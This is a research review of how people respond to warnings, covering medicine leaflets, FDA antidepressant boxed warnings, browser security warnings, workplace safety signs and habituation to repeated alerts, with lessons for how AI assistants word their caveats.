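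Ordinary drug trials can't easily confirm a figure like that. *Sexual dysfunction associated with 5α-reductase inhibitors in the treatment of androgenetic alopecia* (2026) describes two one-year trials in which neither the men nor the researchers knew who was taking finasteride. Erectile dysfunction affected 1.4% of men on the drug and 0.9% on a placebo. Expectation may not have caused the cases in the placebo group, because some men develop erectile dysfunction in any year. To isolate the nocebo effect, researchers have to give people the same pill and vary what they say about it.

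Yang and colleagues describe a trial that compared two ways of describing the side effects of placebo tablets. Some participants read the usual negative wording, which emphasises the people who get side effects, and others read a positive wording, which emphasises the people who do not. Of those who read the negative wording, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read the positive wording. The tablet had no active drug, so the negative wording led about 15 more people in every 100 to blame it.

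Those people may not have felt any worse. Headaches and tiredness are common, and the wording may only have changed what people thought had caused them. That can still do harm if a patient stops taking a useful medicine because of a headache they would have had anyway.

Leaflets may have a similar effect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that none of their trials showed that written information did harm, but in one trial, significantly more people reported a side effect if they had received the information than if they hadn't. The information may have caused some of those symptoms, which would be a harm, or it may have helped patients recognise real side effects that the others had missed, which would be a benefit. We can't tell which from the number of symptoms reported.

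Words for risk can also frighten people more than the facts justify. In a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, those told that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 8.1%, according to Yang and colleagues. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Adding the number to the word does not fully solve the problem. In a trial of 339 people, estimates were higher when the leaflet gave both than when it gave the number alone.

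An AI assistant that mentions a "common" side effect could easily make the same mistake. "About 5 in 100 people get a headache" is safer, provided the assistant has a reliable figure. Order matters too. In one trial reviewed by Nicolson and colleagues, people viewed a treatment less favourably when they read about its risks after its benefits. Chatbots often put their caveats after the benefits.

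### Boxed warnings on antidepressants

The best-known warning that may have deterred useful treatment is about antidepressants for young people. An FDA analysis of short trials in children and adolescents found that those taking antidepressants were about twice as likely as those on a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (2020) gives the relative risk as 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98).

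The FDA first warned about this in October 2003. It then required a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all antidepressant labels from January 2005, and extended it to adults up to age 24 in May 2007, as The Hospitalist recounts. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely for suicidal thinking. According to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*, the FDA's advisory committee was not unanimous about the warning, and the American Psychiatric Association feared that it might do more harm than good.

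In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 that met their standards for reducing bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less mental health care. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicide deaths.

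Soumerai argues that the timing and consistency of these changes rule out coincidence. He recommended that the FDA consider moving the information to the routine warnings or removing it (quoted in Patient Care Online, 2024).

Other researchers deny that the warning caused deaths. In *Duty to Warn* (2020), Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry argue that the trial results justify the warning and that the studies blaming it for suicides are flawed. One of those studies claimed that trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine had found no increased risk in young people, but Spielmans and colleagues think its measure of suicidal thinking and behaviour was probably invalid. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* says that some critics of the warning used poor methods or chose the years that suited their argument.

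Much of the dispute is about ecological studies, which compare trends across whole populations. If prescriptions fall while suicides rise, the people who died may not be those who went without treatment, and something else may have caused the rise. Both of these critiques appeared before the 2024 review, so they don't address its choice of studies. Soumerai and colleagues answered part of the objection by leaving out 23 weaker studies. But even a careful comparison with earlier trends can't rule out the effect of another change at about the same time.

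Several studies found that treatment fell, and a warning about a drug is an obvious reason to prescribe less of it. It is much less certain that the fall led to more deaths. News coverage may have frightened families more than the label did, in which case changing the label now might not undo the effect. The evidence that monitoring did not increase comes from a single study, which is too little to show that the warning had no benefit.

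If doctors did respond mainly by treating fewer patients, it may be because this was easier than the closer monitoring the FDA wanted. Monitoring takes extra appointments, while a doctor can avoid the risk in the warning by not prescribing the drug. Patients and parents can also avoid it by refusing the drug. An AI answer that mentions a frightening side effect could likewise lead people to avoid a drug if it doesn't explain how likely the effect is, what signs to watch for and whom to call.

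### Harm prevented and treatment deterred

A medicine warning should therefore be judged by both the harm it prevents and the useful treatment it deters. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about a drug that would help 980 of them and endanger the other 20. A vague warning that deters 10% of readers at random protects two people and keeps 98 from a treatment they needed. A warning that names the condition that makes the drug dangerous might deter 15 of the 20 and only 10 of the 980. The specific warning is better on both counts, though even the vague one could be worthwhile if the danger were death and the drug only relieved a mild ache.

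If a study counted only how many people avoid a drug, the wrong warning would look better here, because the vague one puts off 100 people and the specific one 25. Counting only how many people keep taking the drug would also mislead, because the 15 who were right to stop would be recorded as failures.

Some patients also have good reasons to refuse a drug that is safe for them. Raynor and colleagues found that some health professionals saw improving adherence as a main purpose of leaflets, while patients thought an informed decision not to take a medicine was an acceptable result. Refusing a statin is an informed decision if the patient understands the risks and decides the benefit is too small, but not if they refuse because they took "rare" to mean a chance of nearly one in five. A number in the leaflet might have changed the second patient's mind.

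## Why do people obey some computer security warnings and ignore others?

People are most likely to obey a computer security warning when it stops what they are doing, makes the safe choice easy and hasn't often been a false alarm. Understanding the warning seems to matter less. The evidence on behaviour is much better than for medicine leaflets, because browsers can record how millions of people respond to real warnings.

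### Warnings that interrupt

A browser warning is usually a full page that appears in place of the website someone is trying to open. A malware warning means that the site could infect their computer, and a phishing warning means that it may be a fake that steals passwords. A connection warning means that the browser can't confirm it has reached the real site, so someone on the network could be reading what the user sends. (Engineers call these SSL warnings, after the technology that encrypts web traffic.)

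A user who sees a browser warning can leave or continue to the site, and researchers call continuing "clicking through". If people click through 30 of every 100 warnings, the click-through rate is 30% and adherence is 70%. Clicking through isn't always a mistake. Malware and phishing warnings are almost never false alarms, but a connection warning often appears only because the owner set up the site badly, and the browser usually can't tell that from an attack.

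Some older warnings were passive, meaning people could carry on without responding to them. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared passive and active warnings in *You've Been Warned*. They had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay, then sent them fake emails from those companies with links to fake login pages.

| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
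| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was a small box that offered no choices. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing by then dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people missed it at least once this way. The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, not at random, so the gap between the two interrupting warnings may partly reflect differences between the browsers' users. Such differences are less likely to explain the gap between 0 of 20 and 9 of 10.

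### What 25 million warnings showed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to 25.4 million full-page warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed most warnings of every kind except Chrome's connection warnings, but the evidence is uneven. About two-thirds of the 25 million warnings were Chrome connection warnings, while the finding that Firefox users ignored 33.0% of connection warnings is based on only 10,976 warnings, shown to people testing a pre-release version.

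Earlier laboratory studies had made users look much more careless. In one, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Studies of product labels showed the opposite pattern, probably because people lose nothing by obeying a label in an imaginary shop. But a participant asked to look up a bank balance can't finish the task if they obey the security warning, and may assume the researcher will keep them safe if they ignore it.

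Many users decided too quickly to have read much. Of those who clicked through Chrome's connection warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of these warnings. If an AI assistant put an important detail behind a similar link, most people would probably miss it.

### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

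The large gap between the browsers' connection warnings led to a randomised experiment, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014). Chrome users saw either the ordinary warning or one of six altered designs. The researchers recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days.

One design copied Firefox's warning almost exactly. Chrome users clicked through it 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. That difference accounts for 12 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers. The copy left out Firefox's final confirmation box, where about 15% of people turned back. The researchers estimated that this box could explain another 8 points. Design therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

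Several changes to the warning made little or no difference. A picture of a policeman left the click-through rate at 68.9%, and a picture of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. Restyling the copy of Firefox's warning in Google's colours had no clear effect. Requiring an extra click stopped few people, since 98% of those who took the first step past that warning also took the second.

Another likely cause was how long each browser stored a user's decision to override a warning. By default, Firefox didn't repeat a warning that someone had overridden for a site, whereas Chrome showed it again after a restart. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) reports an experiment with 1.6 million warnings, in which users obeyed 56% of warnings under Chrome's old policy and 75% when Chrome stored their decisions for three months.

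Much of that rise could come from showing fewer repeat warnings. Suppose users obey 56 of every 100 warnings and override 44, and that 25 of the 44 are repeats on sites they have already decided to trust. If Chrome stops showing those repeats, users obey 56 of the remaining 75, or about 75%, even though nobody has behaved differently. The result doesn't show that people took the remaining warnings more seriously, though Weinberger and Felt hope that they will over time.

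Remembering users' decisions for longer also makes their mistakes last longer. When a warning returned after three months, users reversed their earlier decision 26% of the time, compared with 16% under the old policy. Google compromised by remembering decisions for one week.

### The Chrome redesign

A new design for Chrome's connection warning had a much larger effect than the pictures did. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign, which replaced technical language about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers stealing information such as passwords. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind another link, marked "Advanced".

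They tested the wording and the layout in a randomised experiment with about 18,000 warnings.

| Wording | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording barely changed adherence in the old layout, but the new layout nearly doubled it. No group saw the old wording in the new layout, so the clearer text may have contributed to that increase once the blue button showed people what to do. After Google released the grey version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, which suggests that novelty was not the main reason for the rise.

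### Obeying without understanding

The new wording was easier to read, but it did little to help people understand the risk. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the text of a warning and asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking their email. The right answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. The share who answered correctly was 37.7% with the old text and 49.2% with the new text, and the higher score is about what people would get by guessing.

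People also misunderstood which information was at risk. The survey asked what a hacker might see if people ignored a warning on their bank's website. Whichever text they read, just 18% chose the answer that listed only their bank statements. Most chose an answer that also included films they had watched and documents on their computer. The survey showed every text in the same plain layout, so it didn't test whether the redesigned page as a whole improved understanding.

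Some people in the phishing experiment also obeyed warnings they had misunderstood. About a third of those who left the fake sites still believed that the emails were genuine and that leaving would cancel their orders. Two others repeatedly closed the warning without reading it because they thought the websites were broken. The warnings protected these people from the fake sites, but probably wouldn't help them recognise the next fake email.

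People can obey a warning without understanding it if the warning is almost always right, as malware warnings are. This works less well for connection warnings, which are more often false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 connection warnings come from real attacks, and a redesign raises the share of warnings people obey from 37% to 62%, for real and false alarms alike. The redesign would prevent two or three more attacks and stop about 250 more harmless visits. That is worthwhile if an attack could empty someone's bank account and a lost visit wastes a minute of their time, but not if they urgently need the site.

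Felt and Ainslie's team could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so nobody knows the actual trade-off. They want users to understand warnings, with obedience as a fallback, because people who understand the danger can respond differently to real attacks and false alarms.

### How warnings lose credibility

People had good reasons to doubt connection warnings. *Crying Wolf*, a 2009 study by Sunshine and others, tested these warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. According to Akhawe and Felt, 90% clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 to reach their bank's website, and 55% clicked through the more complicated warning in Firefox 3. The rates were only 5 to 10 percentage points higher for a university library's website, where much less was at stake.

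Sunshine's team also found that about a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false warnings. Someone who kept seeing these warnings on ordinary sites without coming to harm could reasonably conclude that the next warning was false too. They would usually be right, but the assumption would leave them exposed in a real attack.

False alarms can also discredit other warnings that look similar. In the phishing experiment, Internet Explorer's interrupting warning resembled the one it used for connection problems. Half the people who saw it said they had seen it before, and some ignored it because they mistook it for the less serious warning. Only 20% of the Firefox group recognised their warning, and everyone in the group obeyed it. Egelman and colleagues recommend making serious warnings look different from minor ones.

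People can disbelieve an accurate warning if they trust the website more. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites new to them. In a survey, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into reputable sites.

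Users might dismiss an AI assistant's caveat for the same reason if its previous answers had all been good. People may be more likely to heed a warning if another source confirms it. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network triggered malware warnings on popular sites, including YouTube. Some news outlets told people to heed the warnings, and the share of Chrome's warnings that users clicked through fell from 15% to 8%. This was a single event, so the news reports may not have caused the drop.

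Later evidence suggests that no single problem explains why people ignore modern warnings. *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring them, which varied with the situation, and the study found no dominant failure such as habituation. This may be partly because Chrome had by then redesigned its connection warning and begun repeating it less often. The survey may also have missed some habituation, since people may be unaware of their own habits.

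People also ignore or dismiss requests they don't want to deal with, such as Chrome's prompts asking whether a website may use features like their location. Harbach, in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, used 28 days of data from more than 100 million installations of Chrome. Users ignored or dismissed prompts about location and notifications most often. Those who didn't grant permission also found the prompts more annoying and disruptive.

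### From browser warnings to AI answers

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of browser-style warnings on information. The researchers asked 40 people to find facts through Google and added disinformation warnings to some results. Participants routinely ignored a short note beside a search result, but they noticed a full-page warning after clicking on a result, and many then looked for the answer elsewhere.

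A second study, with 238 crowdworkers and eight full-page warning designs, confirmed that interruptions changed where people looked for information. Some designs explained the problem well and others conveyed a risk of harm, but neither understanding nor fear seemed to determine how people responded. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may have gone elsewhere simply because the warning was in their way. In the first study, the researchers had told participants about a second website with the answer, so leaving took very little effort.

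The line under an AI assistant's text box is more like the note beside a search result than a browser warning, because users can read the answer and type another question without looking at it. A browser warning also appears before the site loads, whereas users may notice the line under an answer only after they have read and believed the answer. The caveat may still help at that point, because a caveat about ibuprofen, for example, only has to reach users before they take the pill.

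A browser warning also appears only when the browser has detected a possible problem with a particular site. The AI's line about possible mistakes appears with every answer, as if a browser showed the same malware warning on every website.

Finally, a browser warning has a button that takes the user away from the danger, while an AI caveat such as "Check important information" leaves the checking to the user. A link to a good source or a button to call a pharmacist would be closer to what the browser offers.

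A specific warning in an AI answer can serve most of the purposes of a browser warning without blocking the page. For example, "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin; ask a pharmacist for a safer painkiller" identifies one danger and gives the reader something to do before they take the pill.

Blocking every doubtful answer until the user clicks "continue" would probably work badly, because AI models are much worse at spotting their own errors than browsers are at spotting malware. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models' confidence only roughly indicated which answers were wrong. Many interruptions would be false alarms, and users could learn to click through them as they did with connection warnings. Interrupting makes more sense when the assistant can reliably identify the danger, as with a well-known drug interaction.

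## When do people obey safety signs at work?

People are most likely to obey a safety sign when obeying takes little effort and others nearby are obeying it too. Standard colours and words such as CAUTION seem to matter much less. Even a good sign leaves some people unprotected, so safety specialists prefer to remove the danger where they can. An AI assistant can often do the same by changing its answer instead of adding a warning.

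### Why signs rank low

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in what they call the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five levels in order of preference:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. **Substitution** replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
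3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from people, using barriers or ventilation.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, rest breaks or less time near the hazard.
5. **Personal protective equipment** includes gloves, safety glasses and respirators.

NIOSH says the first three levels of control work better because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". The last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. NIOSH doesn't mention signs, but the University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which follows an American safety standard, puts signs, alarms and labels on the fourth level. A sign that tells people to wear goggles depends on both of the last two levels, because people have to follow the sign and wear the goggles properly every time.

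Ford Escorts from the early 1990s had labels on the sun visors with instructions to wear both the shoulder belt and the lap belt. A motor moved the shoulder belt into place whether or not anyone read the label, but people had to fasten the lap belt themselves. In *Safety Signs & Labels*, Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002) compared four model years in American crash records and found that only 58% to 65% of people in the front seats had fastened the lap belt. The true share was probably lower, because crash investigators relied heavily on what people told them.

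Measures higher up the list can create new dangers. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet*, mirrors at blind corners protect pedestrians from forklifts, but maintenance workers have to climb ladders to clean them. Warnings have side effects too, such as the extra noise from the forklifts' reversing alarms.

Smith describes manufacturers' shorter version of the hierarchy: design the hazard out, guard against it, and warn only about what is left. A warning is usually the cheapest of the three, so it is tempting to start with it. Pepper (1989), in *Warning Signs*, argues that American courts made this worse by treating warnings as an easy, low-cost alternative, so other kinds of safety engineering were too often ignored.

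### How much effort a sign asks for

In a 1985 experiment by Godfrey and others, signs changed how office workers used a telephone, a copier, a drinking fountain and a doorway, but compliance fell markedly when obeying the sign took more effort. Pepper's review describes this experiment, so Pepper goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that warnings affect behaviour at all.

People may ignore a safety sign if obeying it takes a few extra steps. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes a 1989 study in which Wogalter and others tested a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was only several feet away.

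In a much larger experiment, which Young and colleagues review, the safe door was also close by. Researchers set up a scaffold in front of three adjoining doors and watched 4,620 people go in. When a sign told people to use the centre door, significantly more avoided the doors with the scaffold hazard. A plain black-and-white sign worked as well as one with a coloured border, a symbol and the word CAUTION.

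The same two styles of sign worked equally badly on 420 racquetball players. Only 10% wore protective eyewear after seeing either one, and the researchers concluded that the official-looking sign was no better than no warning. *IE 2001 Product Recall* reports that signs about eye injuries increased the use of goggles only when goggles were available beside the courts. To obey the sign, a player who arrived without goggles would otherwise have to go and find some or not play.

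Effort also matters after people have read the warning. In a thesis titled *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave people a chemistry task with a written warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer people wore them when doing so took more effort. Clearer wording would probably not have helped much, since these people had already read the warning.

### Putting the warning where people will read it

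Having safety equipment within reach doesn't help if nobody reads the sign. In another experiment reviewed by Young and colleagues, 37 people mixed harmless substances they had been led to think were hazardous. Gloves and goggles lay on the table, and a sign on the wall directly above told them to wear both. Nobody looked at the sign before starting.

In *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat* (2003), Weaver, Gerber and colleagues used a similar task but put the warning in the middle of the written instructions. About 97% of the students who got a warning said they had noticed and read it. The researchers counted how many of three items (gloves, mask and safety glasses) each of the 112 students wore. Without a warning, the average was 0.28 among students who were less concerned about their health and 0.96 among those who were more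 concerned. With a warning, the reported group averages ranged from 2.00 to 2.83. Starting the warning with the word WARNING rather than NOTICE made no significant difference overall, although thrill-seeking students wore more equipment when the word was WARNING.

These were separate experiments, so the position of the warning may not explain the whole difference. Wogalter and colleagues also found conflicting evidence on whether a warning works better before the instructions or among them. In either place, people come across the warning in something they are already reading, which isn't true of a sign on the wall.

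Forcing people to notice a warning doesn't ensure that they follow it either. Frantz (who ran the drain-cleaner experiments) and others asked 84 people to set up an office that included a filing cabinet. The participants had to peel off a warning label before they could open the drawers. Almost everyone (98%) noticed the label and 57% read at least some of it, but only 14 people (17%) followed its instruction to fill the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 hadn't read any of it, so the label changed what at most four people did.

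In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a plainer label, up to 53% of people complied. Young and colleagues think differences in both the task and the label explain why compliance differed between the two versions. The label may also have blocked the wrong action. A browser warning appears just before the visit it warns about, but this label blocked access to the drawers, while its instruction was about how to fill them. People could remove the label and then fill the drawers as they had planned.

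### What other people do

In McKenna's experiment, participants were also more likely to wear the mask and gloves if another person in the room did, and less likely if that person didn't. This happened whether complying was easy or hard.

*Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) found the same with people spraying paint. One person working secretly for the researchers could raise or lower the use of protective equipment by wearing it or leaving it off. A larger group had the same effect even when only the majority wore it or left it off. This is closer to a real workshop, where someone usually breaks the rule.

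A field experiment on saving water suggests that seeing someone else comply can influence people more than a sign alone. For *The Relative Effectiveness of Models and Prompts on Energy Conservation*, Aronson and O'Leary (1982) put up signs in a university's shower rooms asking people to turn off the water while they soaped. A more obtrusive sign increased compliance but also annoyed people. Far more people complied when they saw someone else turn off the water, and compliance was higher still when two people did so. Nobody was in danger, so people may have copied each other more readily than they would when facing a serious hazard.

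If a whole crew works without goggles, a new worker may reasonably conclude that the sign requiring them is there for legal reasons. Someone following an AI assistant's instructions alone at home has no crew to copy, so the instructions matter more.

### Whose health the sign mentions

Whether people obey a sign may also depend on who it says is at risk. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested this in an American hospital. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients". A third, written by hospital managers, said "Gel in, wash out."

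In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the signs to 66 soap and gel dispensers and weighed the contents to see how much people used in two weeks. In the second, nine months later, they put up the first two signs in eight other units of the hospital. Observers with nursing training secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching patients.

| Sign | Soap or gel used, before and after | Hands cleaned when required, before and after |
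|---|---|---|
| Protects patients | 37.3% → 54.2% | 80.7% → 89.2% |
| Protects you | 35.5% → 34.0% | 80.0% → 79.7% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% → 40.1% | Not tested |

Use of soap and gel rose by about 45% at the dispensers with the patient sign and hardly changed at the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). However, patients may have used some of the dispensers, and weighing the bags of soap and gel doesn't show whether staff cleaned their hands at the right moments.

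The second experiment measured the right behaviour, but its result is less certain than the paper suggests. Hand cleaning rose significantly in the units with the patient sign but not in the others, which doesn't establish that one sign worked better than the other. Calculated from the paper's counts, the difference between the two changes is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5 to 23. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every observation as independent even though the observers watched staff in only eight units.

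Part of the gap between the two signs also comes from support staff such as technicians. Their hand-cleaning rate fell from 85% to 68% after the sign about their own health went up, based on 27 observations before and 22 after. Among doctors and nurses alone, hand cleaning rose by about 11 percentage points with the sign about patients and 6 with the sign about their own health.

Together, the two experiments make it likely that the patient sign helped, at least for the two weeks that each lasted. Grant and Hofmann suggest that medical staff overestimate their own immunity, partly because they have often skipped washing their hands without falling ill. That belief would weaken a warning about their own health but not one about patients. Grant and Hofmann didn't measure what staff believed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, someone who has mixed cleaning products for years without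 harm might take more notice of a warning that mentions a child in the house.

### Signs that people understand

Much of the research on signs doesn't measure what people do. Purswell, Krenek and Dorris (1987), in *Warning Effectiveness*, found few studies of whether warnings worked and many on topics such as how to write them. Fifteen years later, Young and colleagues found that most of the relevant studies measured people's perceptions of warnings and far fewer measured behaviour. Wogalter and colleagues explain that testing compliance is often too expensive or too risky, so researchers instead ask people what they would do.

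People's answers about whether they would obey a sign can be misleading. None of the people who mixed the supposed chemicals looked at the signs before starting work. Yet when they later rated how likely they would be to wear the gloves and goggles, from 0 to 100, the average was 87.6 for the sign with an orange background and the word WARNING, and 69.1 for the plain one.

Ratings sometimes predict which sign people will obey most. In *Effectiveness of elevator service signs*, people rated four signs for clarity and for how willing they would be to obey them. The researchers then posted the signs beside the lifts in six buildings and counted passengers who rode up one floor or down one or two. Passengers complied most with the sign that had the best ratings. Ratings may be a fair way to choose between signs that people will see, but we can't tell from them whether people will see a sign.

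A safety symbol can also meet official standards without anyone checking whether it prevents injuries. Wogalter and colleagues report that the American standard requires 85% of people to understand a symbol, and the international one 67%. Understanding depends on the audience. Pepper describes a study of miners, who worked with the dangers every day, in which at least 85% correctly interpreted 34 of 40 safety messages shown as symbols. In a study of about 4,000 consumers, even the best hazard signs scored only 20% under strict marking.

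### Correcting a cleaning recipe

An AI assistant asked for a strong bathroom cleaner might draft a recipe that mixes bleach with vinegar, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. If it can add a warning about toxic fumes at the end, it could take out the vinegar instead.

Correcting the recipe protects people who never read the warning. In an invented example, 1,000 people use the recipe and 60% obey a warning about the gas, so the other 400 still produce the gas. If the assistant removes the vinegar from the recipe, perhaps 30 of the 1,000 would still be in danger because they had already put another cleaner on the tiles. Adding the same warning to the corrected recipe would reduce that number to 12 if people obeyed it at the same rate.

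NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. An assistant can make either change by writing a different sentence, whereas a factory may have to replace its machines. The assistant should first consider whether the job needs bleach at all, since washing-up liquid may be enough for soap scum. NIOSH also advises checking a substitute for new risks. For example, if the milder cleaner doesn't work, the user might add something stronger to it.

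If the job does need bleach, the precautions belong in the steps, as they do with drain cleaner. The steps should include putting on gloves, opening a window, and rinsing away any other cleaner before opening the bottle. Most people can do these right away with what they have at home. An instruction to wear a respirator would probably work no better than the eyewear sign did on racquetball players who had no goggles.

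Some danger remains, because the assistant can't see what is already in the bucket or stop the user from improvising. The step that uses the bleach should include a specific warning: "Mix it only with water. Vinegar, toilet cleaner or ammonia can react with it to make a poisonous gas that could harm you and anyone else in the house."

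## What happens when people see warnings again and again?

People usually follow a warning less often the more often they see it. In the best field experiment, students refused 87% of risky phone apps at first but only 55% three weeks later when the warning always looked the same. Doctors who get more alerts accept a smaller share of them. Studies of whether false tornado alarms make people less careful have had mixed results. The main trials of AI caveats were too short to show whether the caveats lose their effect with repetition.

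A warning can lose its effect through habituation, false alarms or dilution. With habituation, people stop paying attention to a warning they have seen many times. After false alarms, they notice the warning but have learned to doubt it. With dilution, they read a serious warning among trivial ones and judge the whole set to be less serious.

Someone taking warfarin might stop noticing the warning under the text box, or might notice it but think that the assistant has never been wrong before. They might also read that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding, heartburn and a dry mouth, and conclude that it sounds fairly harmless. These problems need different remedies. A new colour may get someone to notice the warning again, but it won't convince a person who has already seen twenty false alarms.

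### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018) built an app store for Android phones and told students that someone else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten little-known apps, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, they saw a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. Most lists contained only harmless permissions, such as changing the wallpaper. The others included a risky permission: charging the student's credit card, deleting their photos, recording through the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data.

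The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two versions of the warning. For 55 students, only the list of permissions changed. For the other 47, the design also changed, with 16 variations, half of them animated. The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings, or about 4.7 each per weekday, and 2,695 of the warnings listed a risky permission.

Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw different designs refused 76%, a statistically significant difference.

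The researchers also fitted a model of how quickly the effect wore off. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a student refuses a risky app. With the unchanging design, the log-odds start at 2.082, which means odds of about 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of refusing. They fall by 0.027 for every warning the student has already seen. An average student saw about 71 warnings over the 15 days, which lowers the log-odds to 2.082 − (71 × 0.027) = 0.165, or a 54% chance of refusing. Both percentages are close to what the students actually did.

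Each warning lowered the odds of refusing by less than 3%, but the reductions compounded. At that rate, the odds halve after about 26 warnings, which the students saw in five or six days. When the warning's design varies, they halve after about 58.

Time away from the warnings also seemed to help. In the model, the odds of refusing were about 2.2 times as high when a warning about a risky app followed a break of at least a day. For a student whose refusal rate for risky apps had fallen to 54%, that would raise it to roughly 70%. The paper reports this effect as significant, but its p-values appear to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

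We can't infer much about ordinary phone users from the 87% starting point, because the researchers had told students which four permissions to refuse, quizzed them on the list and warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. The experiment therefore measured whether students kept applying a rule they already knew. The students all came from one American university, and the researchers excluded 32 others who dropped out early. Still, the decline is more striking because these students had a clear rule and a reason to follow it.

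Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. But that was true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them at the end, which probably arose because one group saw the same design every time. The 11-point fall among students who saw varied designs is harder to interpret. It could come from habituation, from learning that nothing bad happened, or from boredom with the task.

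About 63% of the warnings listed only harmless permissions. Students with the unchanging design saw the same box whether an app requested permission to change their wallpaper or spend their money, and had to read the list to tell which. People are bad at noticing such differences once a message is familiar. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw a message repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed.

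### Attention over five days

In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues measured attention directly. Fifteen people spent about half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five days while a device tracked their eyes. They saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in appearance.

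Each warning stayed on screen for three seconds. People's eyes came to rest on it an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Activity in parts of the brain that process images also fell as the warnings repeated. By both measures, people habituated less to the warnings that changed.

Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repeat reduced attention by about a quarter of a glance, so three repeats reduced it by about three-quarters, and people regained a little over a third by the next day. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days but no significant recovery on the fifth. That could mean breaks help less as a warning becomes more familiar, though the researchers' direct tests of this gave mixed results. Changing the warning's design did not significantly increase the overnight recovery.

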